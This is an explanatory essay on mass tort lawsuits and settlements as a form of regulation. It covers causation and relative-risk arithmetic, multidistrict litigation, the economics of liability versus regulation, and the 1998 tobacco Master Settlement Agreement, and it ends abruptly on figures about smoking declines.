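# Mass tort lawsuits and settlements as a way of governing slow, widespread harms

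## What is a mass tort, and why is it used against harms spread over many people and years?

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages or change its conduct. Most torts involve very few people, as when a driver runs a red light, hits a cyclist and pays for the broken leg. In a mass tort, many plaintiffs sue over injuries they attribute to the same product or conduct, and the lawsuits are handled or settled together. The best-known American examples involve cigarettes, asbestos and prescription opioids. States, cities and families have since brought similar suits against fossil fuel producers and social media companies.

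Some of these cases have set rules that people usually expect from a legislature or an agency. To end thousands of claims, a company may accept limits on how it advertises, designs or sells its product. Legal scholars use the term "regulation through litigation" for the use of lawsuits, and especially settlements, to impose rules on future conduct that no legislature or agency has imposed. How far this can go depends a good deal on what a plaintiff has to prove, and tort law's rules of proof developed around accidents rather than injuries that take decades to appear.

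### What a plaintiff has to prove

The basic claim is negligence. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused the plaintiff's injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50 percent.

Other claims change parts of this list. Under product liability law, liability often depends on whether the product was defective because of its design, manufacture or lack of an adequate warning, rather than on how careful the maker was. State consumer protection statutes prohibit unfair or deceptive practices, and an attorney general can often seek penalties under them for misleading marketing without proving that it made any particular person ill. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right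 that the public shares, such as health or safety. Governments long used this claim against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to reduce a continuing harm, or pay for reducing it, rather than compensate someone for a past injury.

Causation in the cyclist's case takes a few minutes to establish. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), part of a handbook for judges, contrasts traumatic injury with disease from toxic substances, where causation is often difficult to establish and depends on scientific evidence. A plaintiff needs to show both general causation, meaning that something can cause the injury at all, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this plaintiff's injury. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, bears mainly on general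 causation, as an earlier edition of the same handbook, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, explains.

### Exhaust from a busy road

Diffuse cumulative harm builds up slowly, falls on many people and usually has several contributing causes. For example, suppose a child grows up beside a busy road and develops asthma at nine. Thousands of drivers, a dozen carmakers and several refineries each contributed a little to the traffic exhaust she breathed, and probably no single contribution would have made her ill by itself. Asthma also runs in families, and dust mites or a parent's cigarettes can bring it on. No doctor can tell from examining her lungs which of these was responsible.

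So her parents don't know whom to sue, and they could not show that any one defendant's share of the exhaust made the difference. The experts might cost more than the case could return. These problems get worse when the latency (the time between exposure and the appearance of the injury) runs to decades, because companies dissolve and records disappear. The deadline for suing may also pass, although many states start counting only when the injured person discovers the injury or should have discovered it.

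### The probability of causation

The hardest of these problems has a simple arithmetic. Epidemiologists compare groups using relative risk, or RR: the risk of disease among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 unexposed people get a disease, and 150 of every 10,000 exposed people do. The relative risk is 1.5. Of the 150 exposed patients, 100 would have fallen ill anyway and 50 would not. If nothing distinguishes one patient from another, the chance that the exposure caused any given patient's disease is 50 out of 150. In general:

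probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

With an RR of 1.5, the formula gives 33 percent. None of the 150 patients meets the more-likely-than-not test, so the defendant pays nothing, although its product caused a third of the cases. With an RR of 20, roughly the figure for lung cancer in heavy smokers, the formula gives 95 percent, and every patient meets the test, including the one in twenty whose cancer had another cause.

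The line between these two outcomes is a relative risk of exactly 2, which a number of US courts have treated as a threshold. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a running survey of case law on the lawyer's blog Tortini, includes a breast implant case in which the court thought a relative risk of 1.24 (19 percent by the formula) too close to 1 to be worth serious consideration. It also includes a 2001 case in which a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above 2. New Jersey's Supreme Court was less strict in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992). It treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence among others, so a plaintiff with a lower figure could still try to rule out the competing causes in her own case.

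Regulators can act on weaker evidence of causation than courts can. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who presided over the litigation about the herbicide Agent Orange, as saying that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability of a causal link is very low, while a court must require the plaintiff to show a probability of more than 50 percent. The National Academies handbook warns judges that a scientist may also call a substance toxic on uncertain evidence, because missing a danger would do much more harm than raising a false alarm. That approach is sensible for a safety agency, but it does not tell a jury whether the substance probably made a particular person ill.

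The formula holds only under fairly strong assumptions. The association must be causal, not the result of bias or of a third factor correlated with the exposure. The plaintiff must resemble the people in the study in dose, age and health, and no other evidence can set her apart from them. The exposure must not protect some people while harming others, because the excess count would then understate the number harmed.

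The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, shows how much this leaves open to dispute. The trial that led to the withdrawal found a relative risk of 1.92 for heart attacks, strokes and similar events, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Under the formula, the best estimate of the probability that Vioxx caused a user's event is 48 percent, with a range from 16 to 68 percent. The participants all had a history of colon polyps and took the drug for up to three years, so a plaintiff who had taken it for a month could not simply rely on the trial's estimate.

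The formula's handling of timing is also disputed. If an exposure causes no additional cases of a disease but brings it on at 60 instead of 70, the exposed and the unexposed have the same lifetime rate of disease. The relative risk is then 1, and the formula puts the probability of causation at zero, although every exposed patient lost ten healthy years. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize US law for judges, has relied on cases of this kind to argue that a doubled risk is a poor test. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this on the ground that epidemiologists can calculate relative risk within particular windows of time after first exposure. That would work well in this example, where only the exposed fall ill between 55 and 65. It works less well where some of the exposed would have fallen ill in the same window anyway, since nobody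 can tell from the counts alone whose disease came early. In such cases the formula's result is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

### One judge, many plaintiffs

Lawyers have found several ways round these difficulties, and the most heavily used is procedural. Multidistrict litigation (MDL) is the US procedure that sends similar federal cases to one judge for pretrial work. A panel of seven federal judges decides which cases to gather, and later cases on the same subject usually follow. The chosen judge then oversees one exchange of documents and one contest over general causation, so thousands of plaintiffs can share the cost of experts whom few of them could have hired alone. (Class actions might seem the natural tool, but the Supreme Court's rejection of two asbestos class settlements in the 1990s made them hard to use for personal injuries.)

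On September 30, 2025, multidistrict litigations (MDLs) accounted for 45.5 percent of all pending federal civil cases. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* lists 197,118 pending MDL actions on that date, and the U.S. Courts' *Table C-1* lists 432,923 civil cases. By June 30, 2026, the Panel's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 203,915 pending actions in 162 MDLs, or roughly 43 percent of civil cases. The second percentage is an estimate because the courts' summary for that date has no civil total. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* shows that 125,478 civil cases, or 26.2 percent of the total, were more than three years old, which implies a total of about 479,000.

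A year before that it was about 60 percent. Most of the drop came from a single docket, so it is little evidence that mass torts have become less popular. Veterans and service members had filed more than 390,000 actions in that docket over 3M's military earplugs. *MDL Cases Soar*, from the dispute-resolution institute CPR, notes that it was the largest MDL in history. By June 2026, two of those actions were left. The 21 largest MDLs still hold 94 percent of the pending actions, and the one over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder accounts for a third. Not every MDL is a mass tort. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Calendar Year Statistics* (2026) classes 61 of the MDLs pending at the end of 2025, or 38 percent, as product liability. Antitrust and data breach cases make up much of the rest.

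The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation rarely sends the cases it transfers back to their original courts for trial, although in principle each one should go back. By September 2025 it had sent back 17,678 of the 1,309,868 actions that had entered MDLs since 1968, or 1.3 percent. Nearly all the other cases that have ended did so in front of the MDL judge, through settlement, dismissal or occasionally trial.

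A handful of bellwether trials guide the settlements. These are early trials of representative cases, which both sides use to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Insurance Business' *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape*, written from the insurers' side, says the results can shape negotiations over thousands of claims that no court ever hears. In the Vioxx litigation, juries sided with Merck in most of the cases that reached a verdict, but some of the losses were very large, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion. To collect, claimants had to document that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, that they had received a minimum number of pills, and that the gap between the two was short enough. They did not have to prove that Vioxx had caused their heart attack or stroke.

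Businesses object to this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *What you need to know about mass tort multidistrict litigation* (2026) argues that lawyers gather as many claims as they can without checking them, and that defendants then settle because of the number of claims rather than their merits. It cites an estimate, which it attributes to the federal Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, that 20 to 30 percent of the claims in mass tort MDLs, and perhaps as many as half, may be marginal or frivolous. The Chamber speaks for the companies that pay, but its complaint has force when people file without having used the product or had the disease, and less when claimants are ill and only the cause is in doubt. With an RR of 1.5, a defendant that paid every patient a third of a full award would pay about as much as the harm its product caused. That is closer to the right amount than the zero it would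 pay if every case went to trial and failed. But bargaining won't necessarily produce the right discount.

Combining cases also means that one ruling can defeat many of them. More than 15,000 actions went into the MDL over the heartburn drug Zantac. In 2022 the judge excluded the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, which disposed of the main cancer claims. The plaintiffs appealed.

### When nobody knows whose product it was

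An MDL does not help a plaintiff who cannot identify the maker of the product. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for the tumors she developed as an adult. Some 200 companies had sold the drug, and after so many years she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her go ahead anyway. The court held that if a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the market, each must pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it can prove that it did not make the pills in question, a rule lawyers call market-share liability. A company with 30 percent of sales pays about 30 percent of each award. It will pay some people who never took its product and underpay others who did, but over many cases the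 total should come close to the harm it caused.

Market-share liability has not spread very far. Courts in several other states rejected it even for DES, and most courts have declined to apply it to asbestos because asbestos products differ in how dangerous they are, which makes a company's market share a poor measure of the harm it caused. The rule also addresses only the question of who made the product. A plaintiff still has to show that the product caused her disease, which was at least half the difficulty for the child beside the road.

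### Suits by governments

Population statistics can be good evidence about a state's medical bills even though they are weak evidence about any one patient. In the earlier example of 150 patients with an RR of 1.5, the defendant wins all 150 cases if each patient sues separately. But if a public health program spent $100,000 on each patient, it can say with some confidence that 50 of them would not otherwise have needed treatment and that treating those 50 cost it $5 million, without having to identify them. Florida's legislature adopted this reasoning in 1994, when it allowed the state to use statistical analysis to prove claims for its Medicaid costs, the bills it pays for poorer patients.

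Defendants reply that such losses are too remote, because the patient was injured and the state only paid the resulting costs. That argument can succeed where there is no statute like Florida's. Governments can get around it by suing for public nuisance, where the injury is to the public itself and the money goes toward reducing the harm from then on. But courts in the opioid cases disagreed about whether selling a lawful product can be a nuisance.

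### What is in a settlement

Payments are the part of a settlement that gets reported. Payments to individuals usually follow a schedule based on diagnosis and length of use, as in the Vioxx case. Governments more often receive installments over many years, sometimes with restrictions on how they can spend the money.

In return, the plaintiffs give a release, a promise to give up the claims the settlement covers. Defendants care about this at least as much as the price, because settling does little for a company that then faces the same claims from other people. Merck kept the right to withdraw from its settlement unless 85 percent of eligible claimants joined. The wording of a release matters for years, because one that covers future claims can protect a defendant from liability for conduct that has not yet caused harm.

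Conduct terms in a settlement govern what a company must do or stop doing, such as where it may advertise or which documents it must publish. They make a settlement look like regulation, but they come mainly from suits by governments, and many mass tort settlements have none. People with medical bills mostly want money, and their lawyers, who take a percentage, have little reason to accept less of it in exchange for a marketing rule.

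Settlement terms also need someone to enforce them. If the parties enter their agreement as a consent judgment, it becomes a court order, and the judge can interpret it, appoint a monitor or punish a violation as contempt. The government then doesn't need to start a new lawsuit each time. A private settlement of individual claims usually gives the judge much less to supervise once the money has been paid. Even a consent judgment binds only the companies that sign it, so a competitor that did not sign can keep doing what the others agreed to stop.

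## When should liability work better or worse than regulation?

A safety regulation applies to every company in an industry before anyone gets hurt, while liability applies afterwards and only to companies that somebody sues. Liability can still influence companies beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. Economists have identified fairly precise conditions under which that reason is strong enough, and slow, widespread harms meet few of them.

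### How the prospect of damages makes a company careful

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2002), gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. Without precautions, it has a 15 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate precautions cost 3 and cut the chance to 10 percent, for a total cost of 13. High precautions cost 6 and cut it to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate precautions are best, because going further costs another 3 and reduces the expected loss by only 2.

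A company that never pays for accidents has no reason to spend anything on preventing them. Under strict liability, it pays for every loss it causes, whether or not it was careless. Its total costs are then 15 with no precautions, 13 with moderate ones and 14 with the most extensive ones, so it chooses moderate precautions without an official having to work out the right level. It makes the same choice under a negligence rule, because spending 3 on moderate precautions frees it from paying damages.

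The two rules differ in how much of the activity they allow. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that a careful company under a negligence rule will engage in the activity too often. In its example, each occasion costs the company 3, so the company goes ahead whenever the activity is worth more than 3 to it. But the full cost, including the accidents that still happen, is 13. This gap is serious where harm accumulates. Every carmaker might meet a reasonable standard for exhaust, and a child beside a busy road could still get asthma because of the number of cars.

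### The four determinants

The example assumes that injured people always sue and that the company can always pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, dropped both assumptions and named four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favor liability, while the chance that an injurer can't pay or won't be sued favors regulation.

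Liability should work better than regulation when the people creating a risk know more about it than an agency does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), the mathematical version of this argument, gives the example of someone cutting down a tree in a backyard. That person has a fair idea of the chance that the tree will fall on the neighbor's garage, and no agency does. With slow harms, this advantage is less clear. A manufacturer knows its ingredients, sales and test results, but it takes epidemiology to find out whether the product causes cancer after thirty years, and a public agency may be better placed to pay for the studies and interpret them. A company that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if it fully expects to pay for any harm. Sometimes, though, the company learns of the danger first and keeps quiet, and the agency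 sets too weak a standard.

**Ability to pay.** A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes, and the prospect of damages does not fully deter such a company. In Shavell's model, a company with $80,000 takes no more care to avoid a harm of $800,000 than a harm of $80,000, since it would lose everything in either case. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. A product that does $1,000 of harm to each of 50 million people does $50 billion of harm, which is more than most companies own. If the injuries take decades to appear, the company may have paid its profits out to shareholders before the claims arrive.

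Liability works less well when those who cause harm can escape suit, a problem Shavell associated particularly with health and environmental risks. The harm may be impossible to trace to its source, may appear only after many years, or may be spread so thinly over so many people that no one finds a lawsuit worthwhile. All three are true of the exhaust from the busy road. If a product less than doubles the risk of a disease, the more-likely-than-not rule can also reduce the company's chance of paying to nearly zero. Multidistrict litigation and suits by governments raise that chance, which is a large part of their value for deterrence.

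**Running costs.** Regulators have to write and enforce a rule whether or not any harm occurs, while courts become involved only after an injury. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that tort suits work well for very improbable events, because developing a rule for each would cost too much. But slow harms usually come from routine exposure and injure a fairly predictable share of the people exposed. Courts then have to deal with thousands of claimants, each with their own medical history. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, found the cost of this to be very high. They cite a national survey in which victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid in tort cases, and studies of asbestos cases in which victims received less.

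From these four considerations Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control the typical accident between neighbors or strangers, and that direct regulation should constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. He also thought that society had already broadly made these choices. That seems generous, and he conceded in the mathematical version that the match was only approximate and that interest groups influence what gets regulated. Where a legislature has done nothing, the practical choice is between weak liability and no control. In his model weak liability is better, at least before legal costs, because the possibility of having to pay leads a company to take some care when it would otherwise take none.

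### A harm that is 25 years away

How weak liability becomes is a matter of arithmetic:

expected liability = p × min(H, A) / (1 + r)^t

H is the harm in dollars, and A is what the company will own when the claims arrive. The smaller of the two is min(H, A), because the company cannot pay more than it has. The probability that it will have to pay if the harm occurs is p. It pays after t years, and r is the discount rate, the annual return it could earn on its money until then. The term p × min(H, A) comes from Shavell's model, which does not account for when the company pays. Dividing by (1 + r)^t converts the future payment into its value today.

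Suppose a company can spend $1.5 billion now to prevent $10 billion of harm in 25 years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, that harm is worth $1.84 billion today, because $1.84 billion invested at 7 percent grows to $10 billion in that time. The precaution is therefore worth taking. A company that was certain to pay in full would take it, because its expected liability of $1.84 billion is $340 million more than the precaution costs.

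If the company has only an even chance of having to pay, its expected liability is $0.92 billion, so it skips the precaution. If it will also have only $4 billion in assets when the claims arrive, its expected liability falls to $0.37 billion, about a quarter of what the precaution costs. In this example, a company with ample assets must believe it has at least an 81 percent chance of having to pay before the precaution makes financial sense.

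The 25-year delay does not by itself weaken deterrence. If the company and society both discount at 7 percent, the delay reduces the present value of the harm and of the liability by the same factor, so a company that was certain to pay would still make the right decision. The same would be true of a 50-year delay. Deterrence weakens because of other things that often accompany delay, including the loss of evidence and of assets.

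One of these is a gap between discount rates. The company uses the return its investors require, while a government weighing illnesses 25 years away may choose a lower rate. At 3 percent, the same harm is worth $4.78 billion today. Any precaution costing between $1.84 billion and $4.78 billion is then worth taking from society's point of view, but the company will reject it even if it is certain to be sued and can pay. Economists disagree about the right rate for harms this distant, so they can also disagree about how much deterrence is missing.

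Managers may have shorter horizons than their companies. A chief executive who plans to leave in five years will not be there for a judgment in year 25. The share price could make her care about it now, but only if investors know about the danger and expect someone to sue.

A delay between the injury and the payment, unlike a delay before the injury, can make the payment worth less than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that courts do not always award interest for the years before a judgment. Suppose the $10 billion of harm occurs in year 15 and the company pays $10 billion in year 25. At a 7 percent discount rate, the present value of the harm is $3.62 billion and that of the payment is $1.84 billion, so the company avoids about half the cost by paying late.

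### Multiplying the damages

There is a fairly simple remedy for escape from suit. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The award should be the harm multiplied by 1/p. A company that pays half the time would pay double when it does pay, and its expected payment would equal the harm:

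p × (H × 1/p) = H

In the example, if the company has an even chance of having to pay, damages of $20 billion bring its expected liability back to $1.84 billion, and it takes the precaution. By this reasoning, damages for a factory explosion that everyone saw need no multiplier, however careless the owner was, while damages for a pollutant that is hard to trace may need a large one.

Increasing the multiplier has no effect once the award exceeds the company's assets. A company with $4 billion pays $4 billion whether the court awards $10 billion, $20 billion or $200 billion, so its expected liability stays at $0.37 billion. For doubled damages to make the $1.5 billion precaution worthwhile, the company would need assets of at least $16.3 billion, considerably more than the harm. Also correcting for the gap between 7 and 3 percent would require an award of about $52 billion.

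Long latency makes this worse for the victims. If the first people to fall ill collect double, the money runs out sooner, and those who fall ill later may get nothing. A court would also have to estimate p, which is difficult because the multiplier is meant for harms where most cases never come to light. No multiplier helps if the rules of proof defeat every claim, because p is then zero.

### Using liability and regulation together

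Liability and regulation can be used together. In his 1983 model, Shavell assumes the regulator knows how dangerous companies are on average but not how dangerous each one is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

He illustrates this with companies whose accidents would cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best single standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care, the right amount for one that would cause $55,000 of harm. Liability alone does better than this standard if companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65 percent chance. It does worse if they have $60,000 and a 50 percent chance.

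In the two cases where liability does well, using both liability and regulation is even better. The threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the minimum, so the regulator can lower the standard to $70 or $76 and burden the safer ones less. In the third case, the threat is too weak to make even the most dangerous company spend more than $86.12, so the standard stays where it was and liability adds nothing.

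Many slow harms probably belong with the third case, since a 50 percent chance of suit would be high for most of them. But the result depends on a regulator that knows the average danger and is free to impose the best standard. If the standard is thirty years old, or the industry helped write it, the threat of suit can add more. The combination also requires that a company can still owe damages after complying with the regulation. American law generally allows this, but federal law sometimes displaces state tort claims, which is known as preemption.

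Settlement terms that govern a company's conduct combine liability and regulation. They can work even if the company could never pay for the harm or would probably escape the next lawsuit, but they tend to arrive after much of the damage is done. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* describes courts in areas such as toxic torts and product liability as having turned themselves into small regulatory agencies, which makes the theoretical distinction between the two systems hard to see in practice.

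### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell's 2010 article caused an argument because it went beyond comparing liability with regulation. They doubted that making manufacturers liable to their own customers is worthwhile for many products, especially widely sold ones. They counted only what liability adds to the protection people already have. Customers leave dangerous brands, as when Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Regulators already cover cars, drugs and aircraft, and studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found no measurable safety gain from liability. Insurance pays many of the medical bills.

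Liability can also correct prices that leave out the harm a product does. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, but buyers think the harm is only 75 cents. Someone who values it at $10.85 will buy it, although its true cost is $11. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, the price rises to $11 and she doesn't buy. Buyers may underestimate slow harms by much more than 25%, which gives liability a larger error to correct. But a manufacturer that expects to pay for only half the harm will add only 50 cents to the price.

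They weigh these benefits against legal expenses of more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell's (2010) later reply to critics, compares the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for each $100 withdrawal. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* adds that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones and, if they are harsher on unfamiliar risks, may discourage products that would have been safer overall.

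The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky objected in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the studies were too few and too rough to justify abandoning a body of law, and that Polinsky and Shavell had not examined markets or regulators nearly as critically. Customers learn slowly, they pointed out. For example, defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. They also argued that the three sources of safety depend on each other, because a lawsuit can uncover the facts that newspapers report and regulators act on. If liability did duplicate regulation, that would be an equally good reason to cut back regulation. Finally, they thought the economists had left out the basic principle that people should be able to hold a manufacturer to account for wrongfully injuring them.

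Polinsky and Shavell answered, correctly, that they had never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. Their article called such liability "often unwarranted", depending on the product. They also complained that Goldberg and Zipursky had called the case for liability easy without counting its costs. That criticism is fair against an argument about deterrence and compensation, but it is weaker against the argument from accountability, since people who think a wrongdoer owes its victim an answer will accept some expense to get one.

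Much of the economists' case does not apply to slow harms. Polinsky and Shavell say that customers respond weakly, or not at all, when a harm is small, rare, hidden, hard to trace or many years away. They also consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers have no purchases to withhold. The child beside the road is also a stranger to the companies that sold the cars and the fuel.

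This makes liability more necessary for slow harms but no more effective. Polinsky and Shavell warn that a court may overlook a worthwhile precaution because, like customers and regulators before it, it lacks good information about the risk. Lawsuits can sometimes produce that information, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, but only if a judge lets the case proceed before the science is settled.

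## What did the 1998 tobacco settlement change?

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. But Viscusi and Hersch (2010) note in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* that the companies had never paid an individual smoker's claim before the 1998 settlement. Company lawyers told juries that smokers had known the danger and accepted it, and they spent so much on each case that many plaintiffs gave up. Proving causation was not the main obstacle, since heavy smokers are around 20 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer.

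In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid. The argument about personal choice was weaker here, because the taxpayers who covered those bills had mostly not chosen to smoke. By 1997, 40 states had filed similar suits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco, Opioids, and Global Settlements* (2019), most of them alleged that the companies had hidden their own research on addiction and disease and had conspired to keep safer cigarettes off the market.

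It was unclear whether smoking had cost the public money overall. Viscusi had calculated that each pack added 58 cents to the country's medical bills but, because smokers die younger, saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing home care. With smaller items included, Viscusi's estimate was a net saving of 32 cents a pack. Mississippi's lawyers called giving the companies credit for early deaths "utterly repugnant to a civilized society". No jury chose between these positions, because no state's case reached a verdict.

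### The deal that died in Congress

In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general agreed on a national settlement much broader than the one they later signed. The companies would have paid $368.5 billion over 25 years, or about 62 cents a pack according to *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (Gravelle, 1998). They would have accepted regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and given up outdoor advertising and vending machines. If smoking by minors did not fall to agreed targets, they would have owed up to $2 billion more a year, although a company that had made every reasonable effort could get three-quarters of its penalty back. In exchange, the deal would have ended class actions, ruled out punitive damages for past conduct and limited the industry's total liability to $5 billion a year.

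Only Congress could give the FDA that authority or take away other people's right to sue. The Senate's version of the deal, the McCain bill, raised the payments to $516 billion and removed much of the companies' legal protection, so they withdrew their support. The Senate rejected the bill on June 17, 1998.

Five months later, 46 states and the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), which did not need congressional approval. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for $36.8 billion. The MSA dropped FDA regulation and the penalties for youth smoking. It also dropped most of what the companies had wanted, because it released only claims by state and local governments, and smokers could still sue.

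### A settlement that works like a tax

The main annual payment started at $4.5 billion in 2000, rose in steps to $9 billion in 2018, and continues for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. The two most important adjustments are for inflation and cigarette sales. The payment grows each year by 3 percent or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher. It also shrinks by 98 percent of any percentage decline in sales from their starting level, so a 10 percent decline reduces a $9 billion payment to about $8.1 billion.

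The companies divide the settlement payments according to their current sales, so a company that sold half the country's cigarettes in 1960 and none in 2000 would owe nothing. Viscusi and Hersch estimate that in the mid-2000s each additional pack cost the company that sold it about 33 cents, or 40 cents including the four separate settlements. They therefore describe the MSA as effectively a cigarette tax.

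Who paid for the settlement depended on how its payments were structured. As Gravelle explained when the 1997 deal was before Congress, a fixed bill does not change the price at which a company earns the most, so its shareholders bear the cost. A charge on every pack raises the company's cost per sale, so it raises its price. The major companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed the MSA.

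Collecting the money from future smokers got around part of the problem of the judgment-proof defendant, because they could supply money that shareholders did not have. Most of the companies' profits were too small to cover the payments proposed in 1997, and some analysts thought R.J. Reynolds might go bankrupt under the Senate's version. But future smokers had not deceived anyone, and many were poor. Redhead (1999), in *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement (1998)*, cites an estimate by Congress's tax staff that people with incomes of up to $30,000 paid about 47 percent of federal cigarette taxes.

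By April 2024 the states had received $165 billion, according to the State of Connecticut's *Master Settlement Agreement Update* (2024). This is less than the headline figure, partly because Americans now buy far fewer cigarettes.

The conduct terms deal mostly with marketing. The companies may not use cartoons in advertising or advertise on billboards, buses or trains. They also may not sell clothing with brand logos or pay for their cigarettes to appear in films. Each may sponsor one event or series a year under a brand name. The companies also had to close two industry bodies, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and put internal documents from the lawsuits online. A court in each state entered the main terms as a consent judgment.

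Redhead notes that the settlement did not restrict vending machines or advertising in magazines, on the internet or inside shops. The companies agreed not to lobby against certain laws on youth smoking, but they could still oppose tobacco taxes and bans on smoking in public places, which probably mattered more to their sales.

### Companies that did not sign

A manufacturer outside the agreement would have had a cost advantage of roughly 40 cents a pack. The companies that signed insisted on protection against this, and the states had reason to provide it because cheap cigarettes from new companies would have undone the price increase.

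The signatories' payments fall if they lose enough market share to companies outside the agreement and an independent economic firm finds the MSA to have been a significant cause of the loss. The reduction is 3 percent for each percentage point lost beyond the first 2, measured from the signatories' combined share in 1997, so a loss of 6 points would cut the payment by 12 percent.

A state can avoid its part of this reduction by passing and diligently enforcing an escrow law, which requires companies outside the agreement to deposit money for each cigarette they sell. According to the Missouri Foundation for Health's *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Factsheet* (2016), the deposits are almost equal to the signatories' payments and are meant to ensure that money is available if the state later wins a judgment and to stop outsiders from undercutting the public health benefits. A company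 gets its deposit back after 25 years if the state has won no judgment against it.

Every settling state passed an escrow law within two years, since states that failed to enforce one risked losing settlement money. The New Mexico Legislature (2013) warned in a briefing that a finding of lax enforcement could cost the state up to $35 million, its entire payment for 2003. Tobacco companies that signed the settlement have often disputed whether states enforced their laws well enough, and have withheld money during these disputes. New York's dispute lasted a decade and ended with the release of $550 million from escrow, according to CSP Daily News' *New York, Tobacco Cos. Settle MSA Disputes*. Iowa did not settle its dispute until 2023.

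The escrow laws make sense as public health policy, because a cigarette from a new company is as dangerous as a Marlboro. They are harder to defend as a remedy for wrongdoing. A company founded in 2005 could not have misled smokers in 1965, but it has to put nearly as much money per pack into escrow as the companies that did mislead them pay under the settlement.

### Prices, taxes and smoking

Early estimates of the MSA's benefits were projections. In *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (2002), Gruber, Hartman and colleagues started from the 45-cent price increase, or about 20 percent. Earlier research suggested that a 10 percent price increase reduces cigarette sales by about 4 percent, so they expected sales to fall by about 8 percent. They assumed that the marketing restrictions would have no effect, because earlier advertising bans had done little, and that anti-smoking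 advertisements funded by the settlement would gradually reduce smoking by another 5 percent. Overall, they predicted that the MSA would lower smoking by 11 percent by 2003 and 13 percent by 2025. They attributed 90 percent of the reduction to price, which is hard to reconcile with their assumptions of 8 and 5 percent, but price accounts for most of the reduction under both sets of figures.

For Massachusetts, they estimated that people alive by 2025 would gain about 552,000 years of life. Valuing each year at $150,000 and discounting future years gave a benefit of $65 billion. By comparison, the state would receive $4.2 billion in payments and save about $0.1 billion in Medicaid costs. If teenagers did not respond to price, the benefit would still be $36.7 billion.

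These figures do not subtract the pleasure that smokers lose. The economists, whom the state had retained as experts in its lawsuit, acknowledged that much of the benefit disappears if smokers weigh the risks correctly, because people who quit over a 45-cent price increase must have valued their cigarettes nearly as much as the money and health they were giving up for them. But the economists doubted that smokers weigh the risks correctly. In one survey of high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent expected to have stopped within five years, but only 31 percent had.

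Cigarette sales fell in 1999, by 6.5 percent according to the figure Gruber and colleagues used and by nearly 10 percent on another measure. Viscusi and Hersch cite a 2004 study by the economists Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon, which found that the MSA reduced smoking by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5 percent among older adults.

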